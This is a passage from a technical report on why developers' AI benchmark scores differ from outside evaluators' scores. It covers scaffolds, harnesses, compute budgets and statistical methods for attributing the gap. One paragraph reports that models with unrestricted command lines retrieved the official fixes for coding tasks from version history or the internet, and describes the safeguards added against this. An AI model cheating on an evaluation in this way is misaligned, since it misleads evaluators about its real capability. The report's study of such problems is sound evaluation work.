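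The gaps can still show which developers claim more than others. Among the ten developers that LLM Stats lists, the average gap is about +0.26 in standardised units for 16 models from six Chinese companies and about zero for 20 models from four American companies. This only hints at a regional difference that Donahue's test could have missed, because the list is ordered by a risk score and covers 36 of the 49 models, and the two kinds of evidence do not come from the same benchmarks.

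*One prompt is not enough* (2026) offers clearer evidence on direction, though for a different kind of system. It tested embedding models, which turn text into lists of numbers for uses such as search, with many plausible prompts per task. Most of the published scores were above the median score from these prompts. The paper compares this to selective reporting in science but notes that it need not be deliberate, since a developer may publish the result from the prompt that worked best during development. An outside evaluator who picked a reasonable prompt at random would then usually get a lower score, and the offset would be positive.

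Part of the data for a large comparison that would better estimate the offset for language models already exists. Lin and Lin have compiled 5,371 developer-reported scores on 148 benchmarks and also use 5,441 scores from Artificial Analysis. The number of pairs needed depends on how well they match. If offsets vary as little as in Epoch AI's eight pairs, about 21 independent pairs would give an 80% chance of detecting an average offset of 1 point. If they vary as much as in Donahue's data, about 900 would be needed.

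## Designing runs that show where an offset comes from

An average over many pairs does not explain any single offset. When a developer reports 84% and an outside evaluator gets 60%, the cause could be the scaffold, the compute budget, a faulty test machine or a mixture of these. To find out, someone has to vary the settings and measure how the score changes. Such runs are expensive, so it makes sense to start with the results both parties already have.

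### Comparing results task by task

If both parties kept their results for each task, an analyst can look at the tasks on which they disagree. The analyst should first check that the results add up to the published scores. Bulut (2026), in *Model or Scaffold?*, checked 41 runs from the SWE-bench Verified leaderboard and found two with broken files. One run had a reported score of 69.6%, but its file marked every task as failed.

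Suppose that a developer's run solves 400 of 500 tasks and an outside run solves 350, an offset of 10 points. Both runs solve 330 tasks, only the developer's solves 70, and only the outsider's solves 20. The analyst reads the logs of the 90 disagreements and sorts them by what went wrong in the run that failed:

| Reason for the failure | Only developer's run succeeded | Only outside run succeeded | Net tasks | Points of offset |
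|---|---|---|---|---|
| Infrastructure failure | 18 | 2 | 16 | 3.2 |
| Cut-off answer | 22 | 1 | 21 | 4.2 |
| Scoring dispute | 6 | 3 | 3 | 0.6 |
| Wrong answer | 24 | 14 | 10 | 2.0 |
| Total | 70 | 20 | 50 | 10.0 |

Infrastructure failures are separated out first because a crashed machine provides no evidence about the model's answer. Scoring disputes are easy to settle, since each party can run its own scoring program on the other's saved outputs. The remaining difference is the real difference in performance, and here it is small. McNemar's test, which uses only the tasks where two runs disagree, treats a difference as significant at the 5% level when it exceeds about 1.96 times the square root of the number of disagreements. For the 38 wrong answers, that threshold is about 12, so the difference of 10 is not significant.

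A timeout is an infrastructure failure if the server was slow, but not if the model used up its time on a bad plan. Evaluators can fairly rerun a crashed task, but rerunning wrong answers gives the model a second chance and raises its score. Discarding crashed attempts can also change the result a great deal. *Scaffold Effects on GAIA* (Starace, 2026) compared three scaffolds on a benchmark of general-assistant tasks. Excluding attempts hit by a software defect widened the gap between one model's best and worst scaffolds from 14 to 28 points. *Coding Agents Have Converged* (Liu, Liu et al., 2026) advises evaluators to decide how to count missing results before the run and to publish the score both ways.

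Logs can also mislead, because two runs of the same setup give different results on many tasks. In *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026) ran several coding agents ten times each on SWE-bench Verified. For one agent, about 37% of tasks would succeed in some but not all of five attempts. In another case, two attempts at the same task were identical for 93 tokens, until one continued with "Let me search" and the other with "Let me check". Only the second solved the task. An analyst who saw only those two logs might attribute the difference to a setting, so any cause suggested by sorting failures needs to be confirmed with new runs.

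### Bridging runs

A bridging run copies one party's setup except for one changed setting. An outside evaluator who wants to explain an offset can proceed as follows:

1. Rerun the original setup and check that it still gives the original score.
2. List the settings on which the two setups differ.
3. Adopt the developer's settings one at a time, keeping everything else fixed.
4. Repeat each configuration often enough to tell the change from noise.
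5. Run the developer's complete setup, as far as anyone outside knows it, and report how far the result still is from the developer's score.

The offset then splits into parts that add up exactly:

offset = (rerun − original score) + changes from each setting + unexplained remainder

If the rerun's score differs from the original, the model behind the API may have changed. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) recommends recording test dates whenever the provider offers no stable model version. *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) lists the things to keep fixed: the order of tasks, the execution environment, the evaluation script, the API parameters and the stopping rules.

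Changing one setting sometimes changes another too. In Starace's study, the simplest scaffold had a web browser, while the other two had web search and a text editor, so comparisons with the simplest scaffold mix the effect of its design with that of its tools.

Changing a setting may also have no effect because the setting is never active during the run. In *MedicalHarness*, Wang, Zhao and Ding (2026) wanted to measure the effect of summarising a model's history when it grows too long. At the models' normal context limits, the summaries appeared in only 2–5% of attempts, so they ran the experiment with a lower limit. An evaluator who finds no effect should check the logs to see whether the setting was ever active.

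Suppose the developer published 87%, the outsider's rerun gives 60%, as before, and using the developer's scaffold and compute budget raises that to 84%. The remaining 3 points could come from an undisclosed setting, a different model version, or the developer publishing its best run. They could also be noise. If single runs have a standard deviation of 1.5 points, and the developer ran its setup once and the outsider ran it nine times, the remaining difference has a standard error of 1.6 points, so it is not quite significant. A remaining difference of zero would be reassuring but not conclusive, because two overlooked differences can cancel.

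### Why the order of changes matters

The 24 points that these runs do explain still have to be divided between the scaffold and compute. Suppose the evaluator has run all four combinations, including a neutral scaffold that no developer designed for its own model:

| | Low compute | High compute |
|---|---|---|
| Neutral scaffold | 60 | 66 |
| Developer's scaffold | 70 | 84 |

Changing the scaffold first raises the score from 60 to 70, so the scaffold accounts for 10 points and compute for the other 14. Changing compute first raises the score from 60 to 66, so compute accounts for 6 points and the scaffold for 18. An evaluator who reports only one order can make the scaffold look like the smaller or the larger cause without misreporting any score.

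The discrepancy is the interaction, the extra gain from making both changes together:

interaction = 84 − 70 − 66 + 60 = 8

Extra compute raises the score by 6 points with the neutral scaffold and by 14 with the developer's, perhaps because the developer's scaffold makes better use of long runs. The difference is not an artifact of the percentage scale, because if the two effects added up in log-odds, the score with both the developer's scaffold and extra compute would be 75% instead of 84%.

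Changing one setting at a time from a single starting point doesn't measure the interaction between settings. From the outsider's setup, the separate gains are 10 and 6, which leaves 8 of the 24 points unexplained. From the developer's setup, the separate losses are 18 and 14, which exceed the 24 points by 8. Interactions can also be negative. *Where Does Harness-Optimization Value Live?* (2026) reports that improving all parts of a harness together gained far less than the sum of the gains from improving each part alone.

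In extreme cases, changing one setting has no visible effect until another is also changed. *The Double Measurement Confound in Agent Benchmarks* (Zhang, Motaali and colleagues, 2026) examines a data-extraction benchmark whose harness did nearly all the work for the models. Seven models submitted identical data, so they remained tied when an accurate scoring program replaced the faulty one. Once the models had to do the work themselves, the two programs gave very different scores. Testing the scoring program only in the original harness would have missed the fault.

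### Averaging the orders

The Shapley value, a rule from game theory for dividing a joint gain, averages a setting's contribution over every possible order of changes. In the example, the scaffold gets (10 + 18)/2 = 14 points and compute gets (14 + 6)/2 = 10. For n settings, let v(S) be the score when the settings in the set S follow the developer and the rest follow the outsider. The share of setting i is

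φᵢ = Σ [|S|! × (n − |S| − 1)! / n!] × [v(S with i) − v(S)]

where the sum runs over all sets S that do not contain i, and |S| is the number of settings in S. *Compositional RL* (2026), which uses the rule to divide credit among cooperating models, lists the four conditions that single it out: the shares add up to the total, interchangeable contributors get equal shares, a contributor that never changes anything gets nothing, and shares add when one game is the sum of others.

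These conditions make the Shapley value a fair way to divide a gap, but it doesn't predict how much a particular customer would gain from the developer's scaffold. Although the scaffold's share is 14 points, a customer with a small compute budget would gain 10 points from it and one with a large budget would gain 18. The shares also don't show whether the developer was right to use its own scaffold.

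The shares also depend on how the analyst groups the settings. Suppose the scaffold consists of a prompt and a set of tools, and the extra 8 points appear only when the prompt, the tools and the high compute budget are all present. If the analyst counts the prompt and the tools as separate settings, each of the three settings gets a third of those 8 points, and compute's share falls from 10 to 8.7, although the four scores in the table don't change.

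Ming Liu (2026), in *More Is Not Always Better*, shows that a component with a slightly positive average effect can still lower the score in a particular combination. Liu tested all 32 combinations of five scaffold components on a question-answering benchmark scored from 0 to 1. With a small Llama model, self-reflection had a Shapley value, which is a weighted average of its effects across combinations, of only +0.004. But adding it to an agent that had only tools lowered the score by 0.040 on average over ten repetitions. An evaluator should therefore publish the scores for the separate combinations along with the Shapley values.

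### How many runs are enough

The answer depends on the noise between repeated runs and on the smallest effect worth detecting, which should be one that would change somebody's decision. For a test at the 5% level with an 80% chance of success, the number of runs of each configuration is

r = 7.84 × k × σ²/d²

where σ is the standard deviation between runs and d is the effect to detect. The factor k depends on the quantity of interest. Bjarnason and colleagues found a median σ of 1.5 points on SWE-bench Verified, which gives these numbers for an effect of 2 points in a two-by-two design:

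| Quantity | k | Runs per configuration |
|---|---|---|
| Effect of the scaffold at one compute level | 2 | 9 |
| Effect of the scaffold averaged over both levels | 1 | 5 |
| Interaction between scaffold and compute | 4 | 18 |

Detecting an effect of 1 point takes about four times as many runs. An interaction of 8 points, as in the example, would need only two runs per configuration. Runs still need to be repeated at temperature zero, because Bjarnason and colleagues found as much variation there as at normal temperatures. σ is larger on a benchmark with fewer tasks, so a similar benchmark of 100 tasks would need about five times as many runs.

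A pilot can supply σ, but the spread of a few total scores is a poor estimate. Calculating the variance of the results on each task and averaging it over tasks gives a better one. Wang's study of evaluation noise simulated five runs on 100 questions that the model got right half the time. The estimate from the total scores had a variance about 500 times that of the estimate from the separate questions.

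If the budget allows too few runs to detect an effect that matters, the experiment is inconclusive. These numbers also apply only to the tasks in the benchmark, not to tasks of that kind in general.

### Many settings at once

Five settings that can each follow either the outsider or the developer give 32 combinations, and each further setting doubles the number. A fractional factorial design uses a carefully chosen subset, such as the 16 combinations in which an odd number of settings (one, three or five) follow the developer. This subset includes the developer's full setup but not the outsider's, which the outsider has already run.

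Each average effect then compares eight runs with eight others, so every run helps to estimate every effect. With σ at 1.5 points, running each of the 16 combinations once can detect average effects of about 2.1 points. Changing one setting at a time would take 54 runs for similar precision (nine for the starting setup and nine for each change) and would not measure the interactions.

Using only 16 runs requires assuming that interactions among three or more settings are negligible. Without that assumption, the runs cannot separate the five average effects and the ten interactions between pairs. This design cannot distinguish an interaction among three settings from one between the other two. Ming Liu's results suggest that the assumption is often reasonable but not always safe. A model with only the five separate effects predicted left-out combinations well, and better than one that also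 included interactions between pairs. But Liu also found signs of a large three-way interaction, based on a single repetition.

If no interaction involves more than two settings, the average effects from such a design equal the Shapley values. Otherwise they may not add up to the gap, because a factorial average weights every combination equally and the Shapley value does not. A practical compromise is to use the fractional design to find the two or three settings that matter, then run all combinations of those with more repetitions.

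### When the developer discloses little

An outsider who does not know the settings used can try a plausible range of them. Zhang, Xu and colleagues propose a disclosure form that also works as a checklist of unknowns. It includes time and step limits, the list of tools, the treatment of long histories, the rules for retrying and stopping, and any checks on answers before submission.

The evaluator should vary the unknown settings together. In the two-by-two example, changing only the scaffold or only the compute never raises the score above 70, and adding the separate gains gives 76, but changing both gives 84. An evaluator who tested only separate changes would conclude that scaffold and compute could not explain the developer's score. The evaluator should then rerun the best combination from scratch to avoid reporting a lucky high score.

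If a plausible combination of settings reaches the developer's score, those settings could explain the offset, though this does not show that the developer used them. If none does, the cause may be a different model version or a setting the evaluator did not test.

Asking a developer for its logs may reveal more about the source of an offset than guessing. The developer can share the result, token count and reason for stopping for each task without revealing its prompts or its scaffold's code. SWE-bench's maintainers publish task-level results for every submission, which allowed Bulut, and also Liu and colleagues, to analyse the leaderboard without running a model. The descriptions of the submissions are much less useful, and Liu and colleagues found that only 61 of 134 named a single model in a usable form.

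The most informative option is a swap, in which each party also runs the other's setup. Suppose the results are:

| | Outsider's setup | Developer's setup |
|---|---|---|
| Run by the outsider | 60 | 80 |
| Run by the developer | 62 | 84 |

Averaged over the two orders, the setup accounts for 21 of the 24 points and the party running it accounts for 3. Those 3 points come from whatever differs between the parties even when they use the same written setup, such as their servers, access to the model and unrecorded defaults.

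A developer can do half of the swap without revealing its scaffold or anything else confidential. It runs the outsider's published setup, which takes some computing time. In the example, the developer gets 62% with that setup, close to the outsider's 60%. This shows that who runs that setup makes little difference to the score, and that most of the offset comes from the difference between the two setups.

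### Studies that separate models from scaffolds

Developers often test their own models in their own scaffolds, so published scores mix the two. Several studies from 2026 try to separate them by running many models in many scaffolds. They describe each score as

score = overall mean + model + scaffold + interaction + run-to-run noise

The designs differ in ways that affect the answers:

| Study | Models and scaffolds | Repetition | Main weakness |
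|---|---|---|---|
| Wang, Zhao and Ding | 5 × 5, all combinations | 3 runs of 107 tasks | Open-weight models only |
| Zhang, Xu and colleagues | 3 × 3, all combinations | 2 runs of 100 tasks | Models chosen for similar ability |
| Starace | 5 × 3, all combinations | 3 attempts at 139 questions | Tools differ between scaffolds |
| Bulut | 111 × 65, mostly empty | Mostly 1 run of 500 tasks | Teams chose their own combinations |

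Zhang, Xu and colleagues found that scores varied 7.8 times as much between harnesses as between models, whereas Wang, Zhao and Ding found that the model mattered most. The choice of models and harnesses probably explains much of this disagreement. Zhang, Xu and colleagues picked three models with nearly equal scores on a coding leaderboard and three harnesses ranging from minimal to elaborate, which makes a large harness effect more likely. They also found that the ranking of two models reversed in six of nine comparisons, but three of those reversals depend on a single success in 200 attempts. Because such shares of variance depend on the models and harnesses studied, they do not show how much of a particular developer's offset comes from its scaffold.

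Public leaderboards offer more data, but their design is worse for separating the effects of models and scaffolds. In Bulut's SWE-bench data, 93 of the 111 models appear in only one scaffold. When a model and a scaffold appear only with each other, no statistical method can separate their effects without relying on assumptions. Bulut therefore repeated the analysis on the 35 runs whose models and scaffolds each appear in at least two combinations. The scaffold's share of the variation fell from 38% to 14% (interval 2% to 39%).

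A reference scaffold makes such data more useful. On Terminal-Bench 2.0, a benchmark of tasks in a computer terminal, the organisers ran many models in their own reference scaffold. Bulut estimated the models' abilities from all the other scaffolds, and for 25 models these estimates had a correlation of 0.95 with the results in the reference scaffold. If a developer and an outsider both ran each new model in one agreed scaffold, as well as in their preferred ones, they would have a similar reference for comparing their results.

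Bulut disagrees with Liu and colleagues about how much interactions between model and scaffold matter. Liu and colleagues tested nine cases in which two models each ran in the same two scaffolds, and found a significant interaction in six. They conclude that a fixed correction for the scaffold cannot recover the ranking of the models. Bulut also detects interactions but considers them small, at about 5% of the variation.

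Both estimates mix interaction with other sources of variation. Liu and colleagues' test does not account for differences between repeated runs, and submissions with the same model and scaffold names differed by 13 to 116 solved tasks. Bulut's interaction term also includes random noise and unrecorded changes of scaffold version. Repeated runs with fixed versions, as in a bridging experiment, would separate the interaction from these effects.

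The effect of a scaffold can also depend on the benchmark. *Safety Under Scaffolding* (2026) tested six models in four configurations on four safety benchmarks, and the interaction between scaffold and benchmark was about three times as large as the scaffold's average effect. To separate the two, a study has to use the same scaffold on several benchmarks. *Agent Evaluation Reliability* (2026) uses one scaffold for eight benchmarks. The effect may differ between models too. In *SWE-Bench Pro V2* (2026), the choice among the same three scaffolds changed two models' scores by less than 2 points and a third model's by 7.5. An evaluator who has explained an offset for one model on one benchmark therefore needs at least a few new bridging runs before applying the explanation to another model or benchmark.

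## Differences caused by scaffolds and tools

A language model takes in text and returns text. It needs other software, called a scaffold, to open a file, run a command or recall its previous reply, so two parties who test the same model in different scaffolds are testing different systems. The choice of scaffold hardly matters for a single multiple-choice question, but it can change a score by tens of percentage points on tasks with many steps.

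### What a scaffold decides

On a task with many steps, the scaffold runs a loop. It sends the model the task, a list of tools and a record of the steps so far. The model returns an action, such as a command to run. The scaffold carries out the action, adds the result to the record and sends everything back for the next step.

Whoever builds a scaffold has to choose its tools. For SWE-bench Verified, Epoch AI gives models a command line, a text editor in Anthropic's style and a patching tool in OpenAI's style, partly because these tools are associated with the two leading coding APIs. Terminus-2, which several outside evaluators use as a neutral scaffold, offers only a command line.

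The scaffold's builder also decides how much of the earlier record the model receives at each step. Reasoning models generate hidden reasoning before each action. Some scaffolds return this reasoning to the model at the next step, while others discard it and keep only the actions and their results. When the record grows too long, the scaffold can drop the oldest part (truncation) or replace it with a summary (compaction). Truncation is simpler, but it may remove information the model found early on.

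Rules for retrying and stopping also affect scores. A scaffold may let the model try again after a failed command or have a second instance of the model check the work before submission. Epoch AI's scaffold shows the model its remaining token budget after every step. If the model exceeds the budget, it has to submit its work as it stands.

Tools can also let models cheat. CAIS, the Center for AI Safety (a nonprofit, not the government's CAISI), found that models with an unrestricted command line could look up the official fix for a coding task in the project's version history or on the internet. CAIS's *Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro* describes how the center hid the history and blocked GitHub. If only one party takes these precautions, the other's score may be higher for reasons unrelated to the model's ability.

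### OpenAI's objection to the ARC-AGI-3 harness

ARC-AGI-3 consists of turn-based puzzle games without instructions, so the player has to work out both the rules and the goal. People can solve all of the games, according to *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), ARC Prize's paper on the benchmark. The score compares the number of actions a model takes with a human baseline. A model that forgets what it has learned therefore scores lower both because it completes fewer levels and because it wastes actions rediscovering the rules on the levels it does complete.

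In July 2026 OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol scored 7.8% on the semi-private games, which ARC Prize does not publish but has to send to developers' servers during a test. Its predecessor, GPT-5.5, had scored 0.4%. OpenAI was puzzled that a model that had solved open problems in mathematics scored so low, so it examined some of the attempts. The harness discarded Sol's reasoning after every action, so Sol had to work out the game again each time from its past moves and some brief notes. The oldest moves disappeared once the history exceeded 175,000 characters.

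When OpenAI retained the reasoning and turned on compaction, Sol's score on the 25 public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, while output tokens fell by a factor of six. Developers often get higher scores by using more compute, but here the higher score took less. Sol reasoned less before each action when it had access to its earlier reasoning.

Besides citing the higher score, OpenAI argues that a harness without retained reasoning and compaction tests its models under conditions they were not trained for. OpenAI trains its models with both features and uses both in ChatGPT and in Codex, its coding product. It also says it had already traced low scores on another public benchmark to a generic harness that dropped reasoning messages.

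François Chollet, co-founder of ARC Prize, accepted much of this. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*, he rules out harnesses built for the benchmark but allows general API settings available to every customer. He saw "a potential parity issue" when providers use different settings but considered it acceptable if the settings and costs are clearly reported.

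ARC Prize had good reason to exclude harnesses built for the benchmark. The Decoder describes a test with Duke University in which Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 scored 97.1% on a familiar game with a hand-crafted harness and 0% on an unfamiliar one. The first score evidently reflected mostly the skill of the people who wrote the harness. OpenAI's two settings contain no knowledge of the games, so this reason for exclusion doesn't apply to them.

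OpenAI published only the combined effect of the two settings, so nobody outside the company can tell how much each contributed. Sol's score of 38.3% also does not show that it was better than Claude Opus 5, which held the official record of 30.2%. Opus 5 was scored on the semi-private games, and ARC Prize's *Claude Opus 5* (2026) notes that a short testing window allowed a run only at high effort, not maximum.

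The two sets of games also differ in difficulty. ARC Prize expects models to do better on the semi-private games, but with the official harness Sol scored 7.8% on those and 13.3% on the public ones. If OpenAI's settings had multiplied Sol's semi-private score by the same factor as its public score, it would have reached about 22%. An equal gain in log-odds would have brought it to about 25%. Both estimates are below Opus 5's score, so there is strong evidence of under-elicitation but only weak evidence that the ranking would change.

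### GPT-6 Astra with two harnesses

When OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September, ARC Prize tested it with both a standard harness and a provider adapter. The standard harness has the same minimal interface for every provider, and the model carries forward only the notes it writes. The provider adapter uses features that OpenAI designed for its own models, which compact long conversations and keep the model's reasoning between requests in a form ARC Prize can't read. ARC Prize ran each harness at six levels of reasoning effort on the semi-private games.

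| Reasoning effort | Standard score | Standard cost | Adapter score | Adapter cost | Difference in score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Max | 62.7% | $26,098 | 98.6% | $17,332 | 35.9 |
| Extra high | 59.3% | $37,317 | 98.4% | $18,147 | 39.1 |
| High | 54.8% | $40,705 | 99.9% | $18,817 | 45.1 |
| Medium | 38.6% | $48,090 | 98.4% | $19,285 | 59.8 |
| Low | 17.5% | $38,166 | 98.0% | $21,298 | 80.5 |
| None | 35.2% | $49,791 | 96.7% | $23,457 | 61.5 |

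OpenAI's launch page reports a score of almost 100%. The offset is therefore about zero against ARC Prize's best adapter run and about +37 percentage points against its best standard run, even though the evaluator is the same.

Effort changes the score by as much as 45 points with the standard harness but by only 3 with the adapter. Even with effort set to none, the adapter run beats the best standard run by 34 points. The narrow range with the adapter is partly a ceiling effect, since scores of 97% or more have little room to rise. Small differences among the adapter runs probably mean nothing, because ARC Prize runs each configuration only once.

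The explanation that worked for Sol fits most of the table. In the standard harness, Astra had to rebuild its understanding of a game from its own notes, and more effort presumably helped it write and use better notes. ARC Prize found these notes unusually dense. Astra invented a shorthand for recording object positions, game rules and multi-move plans.

The rise from 35.2% to 96.7% in the bottom row is harder to explain. If setting effort to none switches reasoning off, the adapter has no reasoning to keep, and the rise must come from something else, such as how the adapter handles the history. ARC Prize doesn't separate the effects of the adapter's features or explain why Astra did better in the standard harness with effort set to none than with effort set to low.

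The adapter runs were cheaper at every effort level. On the 167 combinations of game and effort level that both harnesses solved, including public games, the adapter used 49% fewer tokens, and its runs were about 3.7 times faster overall. With the adapter, cost fell steadily as effort increased, probably because a model that plans well needs fewer actions, and each action requires another request with the history attached. All twelve runs still cost more than the $10,000 per-run limit in ARC Prize's testing policy, so an evaluator who enforced such a limit would have had no complete score to publish.

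ARC Prize also tested Astra in PRO-LONG, a research harness that let it write and run code. Astra wrote small programs for each game, including a maze solver that it later extended to handle combat and moving guards. ARC Prize treats such results as the combined performance of the model and its tools. It does not compare them with its human results because the human testers had no code interpreter.

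### Why 99.9% against 7.8% misleads

News coverage often compared Astra's 99.9% with Sol's 7.8%. In *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model*, the technology site TNW admits that it had made this comparison too. Astra's score came from the adapter and Sol's from the standard harness, so the 92-point difference reflects both progress between the models and the effect of the harness.

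| | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Standard harness | 7.8% | 62.7% |
| Provider adapter | no published score | 99.9% |

With the standard harness, Astra leads by 55 points. Sol's results on the public games suggest it would have scored 22 to 25% with an adapter, which would make Astra's lead with adapters 75 to 78 points. The progress is very large on either measure, but the 92-point figure overstates it.

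The size of the harness effect also differs between models. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports that by December ARC Prize had scores from both harnesses for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra and Google's Gemini 4 Argon, and that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 led on the standard harness. The higher score for Fable 5.2 below comes from ARC Prize's *Results*, which does not name the harness, though it was presumably an adapter.

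| Model | Standard harness | Adapter | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% | 100% | 29.7 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 81.2% | 97.7% | 16.5 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 49.8% | 97.5% | 47.7 |

GPT-6.2 Astra scores higher than Fable 5.2 with adapters but 11 points lower without them. Subtracting the difference between Astra's two scores from Fable's adapter score would predict that Fable scores 68% without adapters, which is 13 points too low.

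### Scaffolds on coding benchmarks

Developers most often test models in their own products when measuring coding ability. Epoch AI considers the scaffold the most important choice in a coding benchmark's setup. The largest differences it found between scaffolds on SWE-bench Verified were 11 and 15 points.

A test by CAIS shows how much of an actual offset a scaffold can explain. CAIS ran three versions of GPT-5.4 on SWE-Bench Pro, a harder benchmark with 731 public tasks in four programming languages. It ran all three with the Terminus-2 scaffold, then again with OpenAI's Codex to see whether it could reproduce OpenAI's published scores.

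| Model | CAIS with Terminus-2 | CAIS with Codex | OpenAI's score | Offset with Terminus-2 | Offset with Codex |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 50.5% | 54.7% | 57.7% | +7.2 | +3.0 |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 38.3% | 50.7% | 54.4% | +16.1 | +3.7 |
| GPT-5.4 nano | 37.4% | 52.1% | 52.4% | +15.0 | +0.3 |

Switching to Codex cut the average offset from 12.8 points to 2.3. If results on SWE-Bench Pro vary between runs about as much as on SWE-bench Verified, two single runs of the same setup would often differ by 2 points, so most of the remaining offset could be noise. An outsider could come close to OpenAI's results for the smaller models by using OpenAI's own software, but anyone who saw only the Terminus-2 scores might have suspected the company of inflating those results by 15 points.

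Anthropic's models behaved differently. CAIS measured Claude Opus 4.6 at 56.7% with Terminus-2, where Anthropic had reported 53.4%, an offset of −3.3. For Opus 4.5 the offset was only +0.2. Using the neutral scaffold reversed the ranking of GPT-5.4 and Opus 4.6. GPT-5.4 leads by 4.3 points on the companies' own figures but trails by 6.2 points on Terminus-2. Claude models may work well with a bare command line, or Anthropic's own setup may not have been the best one for this benchmark. These results aren't enough to determine which explanation is correct.

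Outside evaluators' scaffolds also improve over time. Epoch AI upgraded its scaffold for SWE-bench Verified in February 2026, which raised scores, but it did not report by how much or compare the new scores with developers' scores. The upgrade should have reduced the offset where a developer's score had been higher. It also changed the execution environments and token limits, so comparing scores from before and after would not isolate the scaffold's effect. Epoch AI now shows only the newer results by default, which prevents readers from mistaking a better scaffold for a better model.

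A developer's own scaffold isn't always the best one for its model. *SWE-Test* (Shi, Lin and colleagues, 2026) gave agents the source code of real programs and asked for an input that would make the program take a particular branch. The agents could check how close each attempt came. On the 60 tasks, two Chinese models did better in their developers' scaffolds than in Terminus-2, and far better in Claude Code, a rival company's scaffold.

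| Model | Terminus-2 | Developer's own scaffold | Claude Code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2.6 | 3.7% | 16.7% (Kimi Code) | 35.0% |
| Qwen3.7-Max | 0.0% | 13.3% (Qwen Coder) | 30.0% |

Shi and colleagues tried each task only once and excluded trials without a valid score. Kimi's 3.7% represents one success, which implies that only 27 of its 60 trials counted, and with so few trials the difference from 16.7% could be chance. The evidence for Claude Code's advantage is stronger. The five models tested in both scaffolds averaged 33.0% in Claude Code and 7.2% in Terminus-2. But a polished product does not suit every model, since Qwen3.7-Max scored only 1.7% in Codex.

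Kimi K2.6 solved fewer tasks in Terminus-2 than in Kimi Code, even though it made more tool calls (a median of 242.5 versus 68). Counting tool calls or tokens would therefore be a poor way to check whether an outside evaluator gave a model a fair chance.

### Do stronger models depend less on the scaffold?

Offsets caused by scaffolds may shrink as models improve. If so, outside evaluators could safely keep simple setups. There is some evidence that the offsets do shrink. Epoch AI says scaffolds matter most for weaker models. CAIS found a gap between Codex and Terminus-2 of about 25 points for GPT-5 but 4 points for the later GPT-5.4. Its results for the mini and nano versions fit the same pattern.

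Starace registered this prediction before collecting data and tested it on GAIA, a benchmark of tasks such as finding facts on the web and reading files. In ReAct, the simplest of the three scaffolds, the model alternates between thinking and acting. In Planner-Actor-Rater, the model takes on separate roles to break the task down, carry out the steps and review progress. In Planner-then-Executor, the model writes a plan without access to tools, then follows it. The table gives the difference in points between each model's best and worst scaffolds, excluding attempts affected by a software defect.

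| Model | Easier tasks (Level 1) | Harder tasks (Level 2) |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 25 | 26 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 13 | 22 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 3 | 28 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 6 | 17 |
| GPT-5.5 | 4 | 6 |

The prediction holds for Anthropic's three models on the easier tasks but not on the harder ones, where Opus, the strongest of the three, gains most from a better scaffold. Opus got 56% of the harder tasks right with ReAct and 84% with Planner-Actor-Rater.

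The smallest differences deserve little weight. The best of three scores can't be lower than the worst, so random error alone can produce a positive difference. If a model were equally likely to succeed on every question in a set, the best and worst of three equally good scaffolds would differ by an average of about 4 points on the harder tasks and 5 on the easier ones. The differences for GPT-5.5 could be mostly random error.

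The 28-point difference for Opus is too large to be noise, but it may be due as much to tools as to planning, because ReAct had different tools from the other two scaffolds. Those two had identical tools, and their estimated advantages over ReAct for Opus are nearly the same. The Haiku results are clearer evidence that planning itself matters. On the easier tasks, Haiku got only 22.6% right with Planner-then-Executor, well below its result with Planner-Actor-Rater, which has the same tools.

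ReAct also used the most tool calls on the harder tasks, averaging 22 per attempt, compared with 9 and 6 for the other two. After a mid-task error, it reached a correct answer 38% of the time, compared with 57% for Planner-Actor-Rater and 51% for Planner-then-Executor. The reviewing role may catch mistakes, and a written plan may remain usable after a failed step, but Starace did not test either explanation.

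Starace switched reasoning off for every model, so these results are weak evidence about the reasoning models that developers now advertise. Still, the combined evidence does not justify assuming that the problem will disappear. A simple scaffold may no longer lower a model's scores on easy tasks but still lower them on tasks the model has only just become able to do, which are the tasks that new benchmarks contain.

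### The type of API

What a scaffold can do depends partly on the API it uses to reach the model. Many providers offer an interface compatible with OpenAI's older Chat Completions API, which lets an evaluator test dozens of models with one program. However, the compatible interface may lack features of the provider's own API. Anthropic's, for example, supports only some of them.

Epoch AI cites two developers' estimates of how much the choice of API affects benchmark scores. OpenAI reports a gain of up to 3 points on SWE-bench Verified from its newer Responses API, and MiniMax reports a gain of 23 points on tau-bench from its own API. The estimates concern different models and benchmarks, so they do not show that MiniMax's models are more sensitive to the choice of API. Both companies have a commercial interest in moving customers to their own APIs. An outside evaluator could check each claim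 cheaply by running the same benchmark through both APIs with everything else fixed.

The Responses API retains Sol's reasoning across tool calls when the evaluator passes the identifier of the previous reply. Evaluators who use an interface without this feature may unintentionally lose the reasoning. The settings recorded with a score should therefore include the type of API as well as the scaffold.

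Testing every provider through an identical interface can also put some at a disadvantage. According to The Decoder, the dispute over Sol centers on whether ARC Prize used an older OpenAI-style API that lacked features Anthropic's API already offered. If it did, the comparison with Opus 5 disadvantaged OpenAI, even though ARC Prize meant to test everyone the same way.

### A common scaffold or the developer's own

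Those who favour a common scaffold want differences in scores to reflect differences between models. Epoch AI warns that customising the harness for each model makes comparisons difficult and encourages people to keep adjusting it until the benchmark score rises. A common scaffold can also be simple and public, so others can repeat the test. ARC Prize also favours a common scaffold because it believes that a future artificial general intelligence should be able to solve its games through a minimal interface, deciding for itself what to write down.

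Developers reply that nobody uses a model without software around it. A customer who pays for Codex gets compaction and retained reasoning, and a score measured without them underestimates what the product can do. Epoch AI agrees that measuring the limits of current capability requires using leading products such as Claude Code. Underestimates matter most in safety evaluations, where they could lead people to believe that a dangerous capability is absent.

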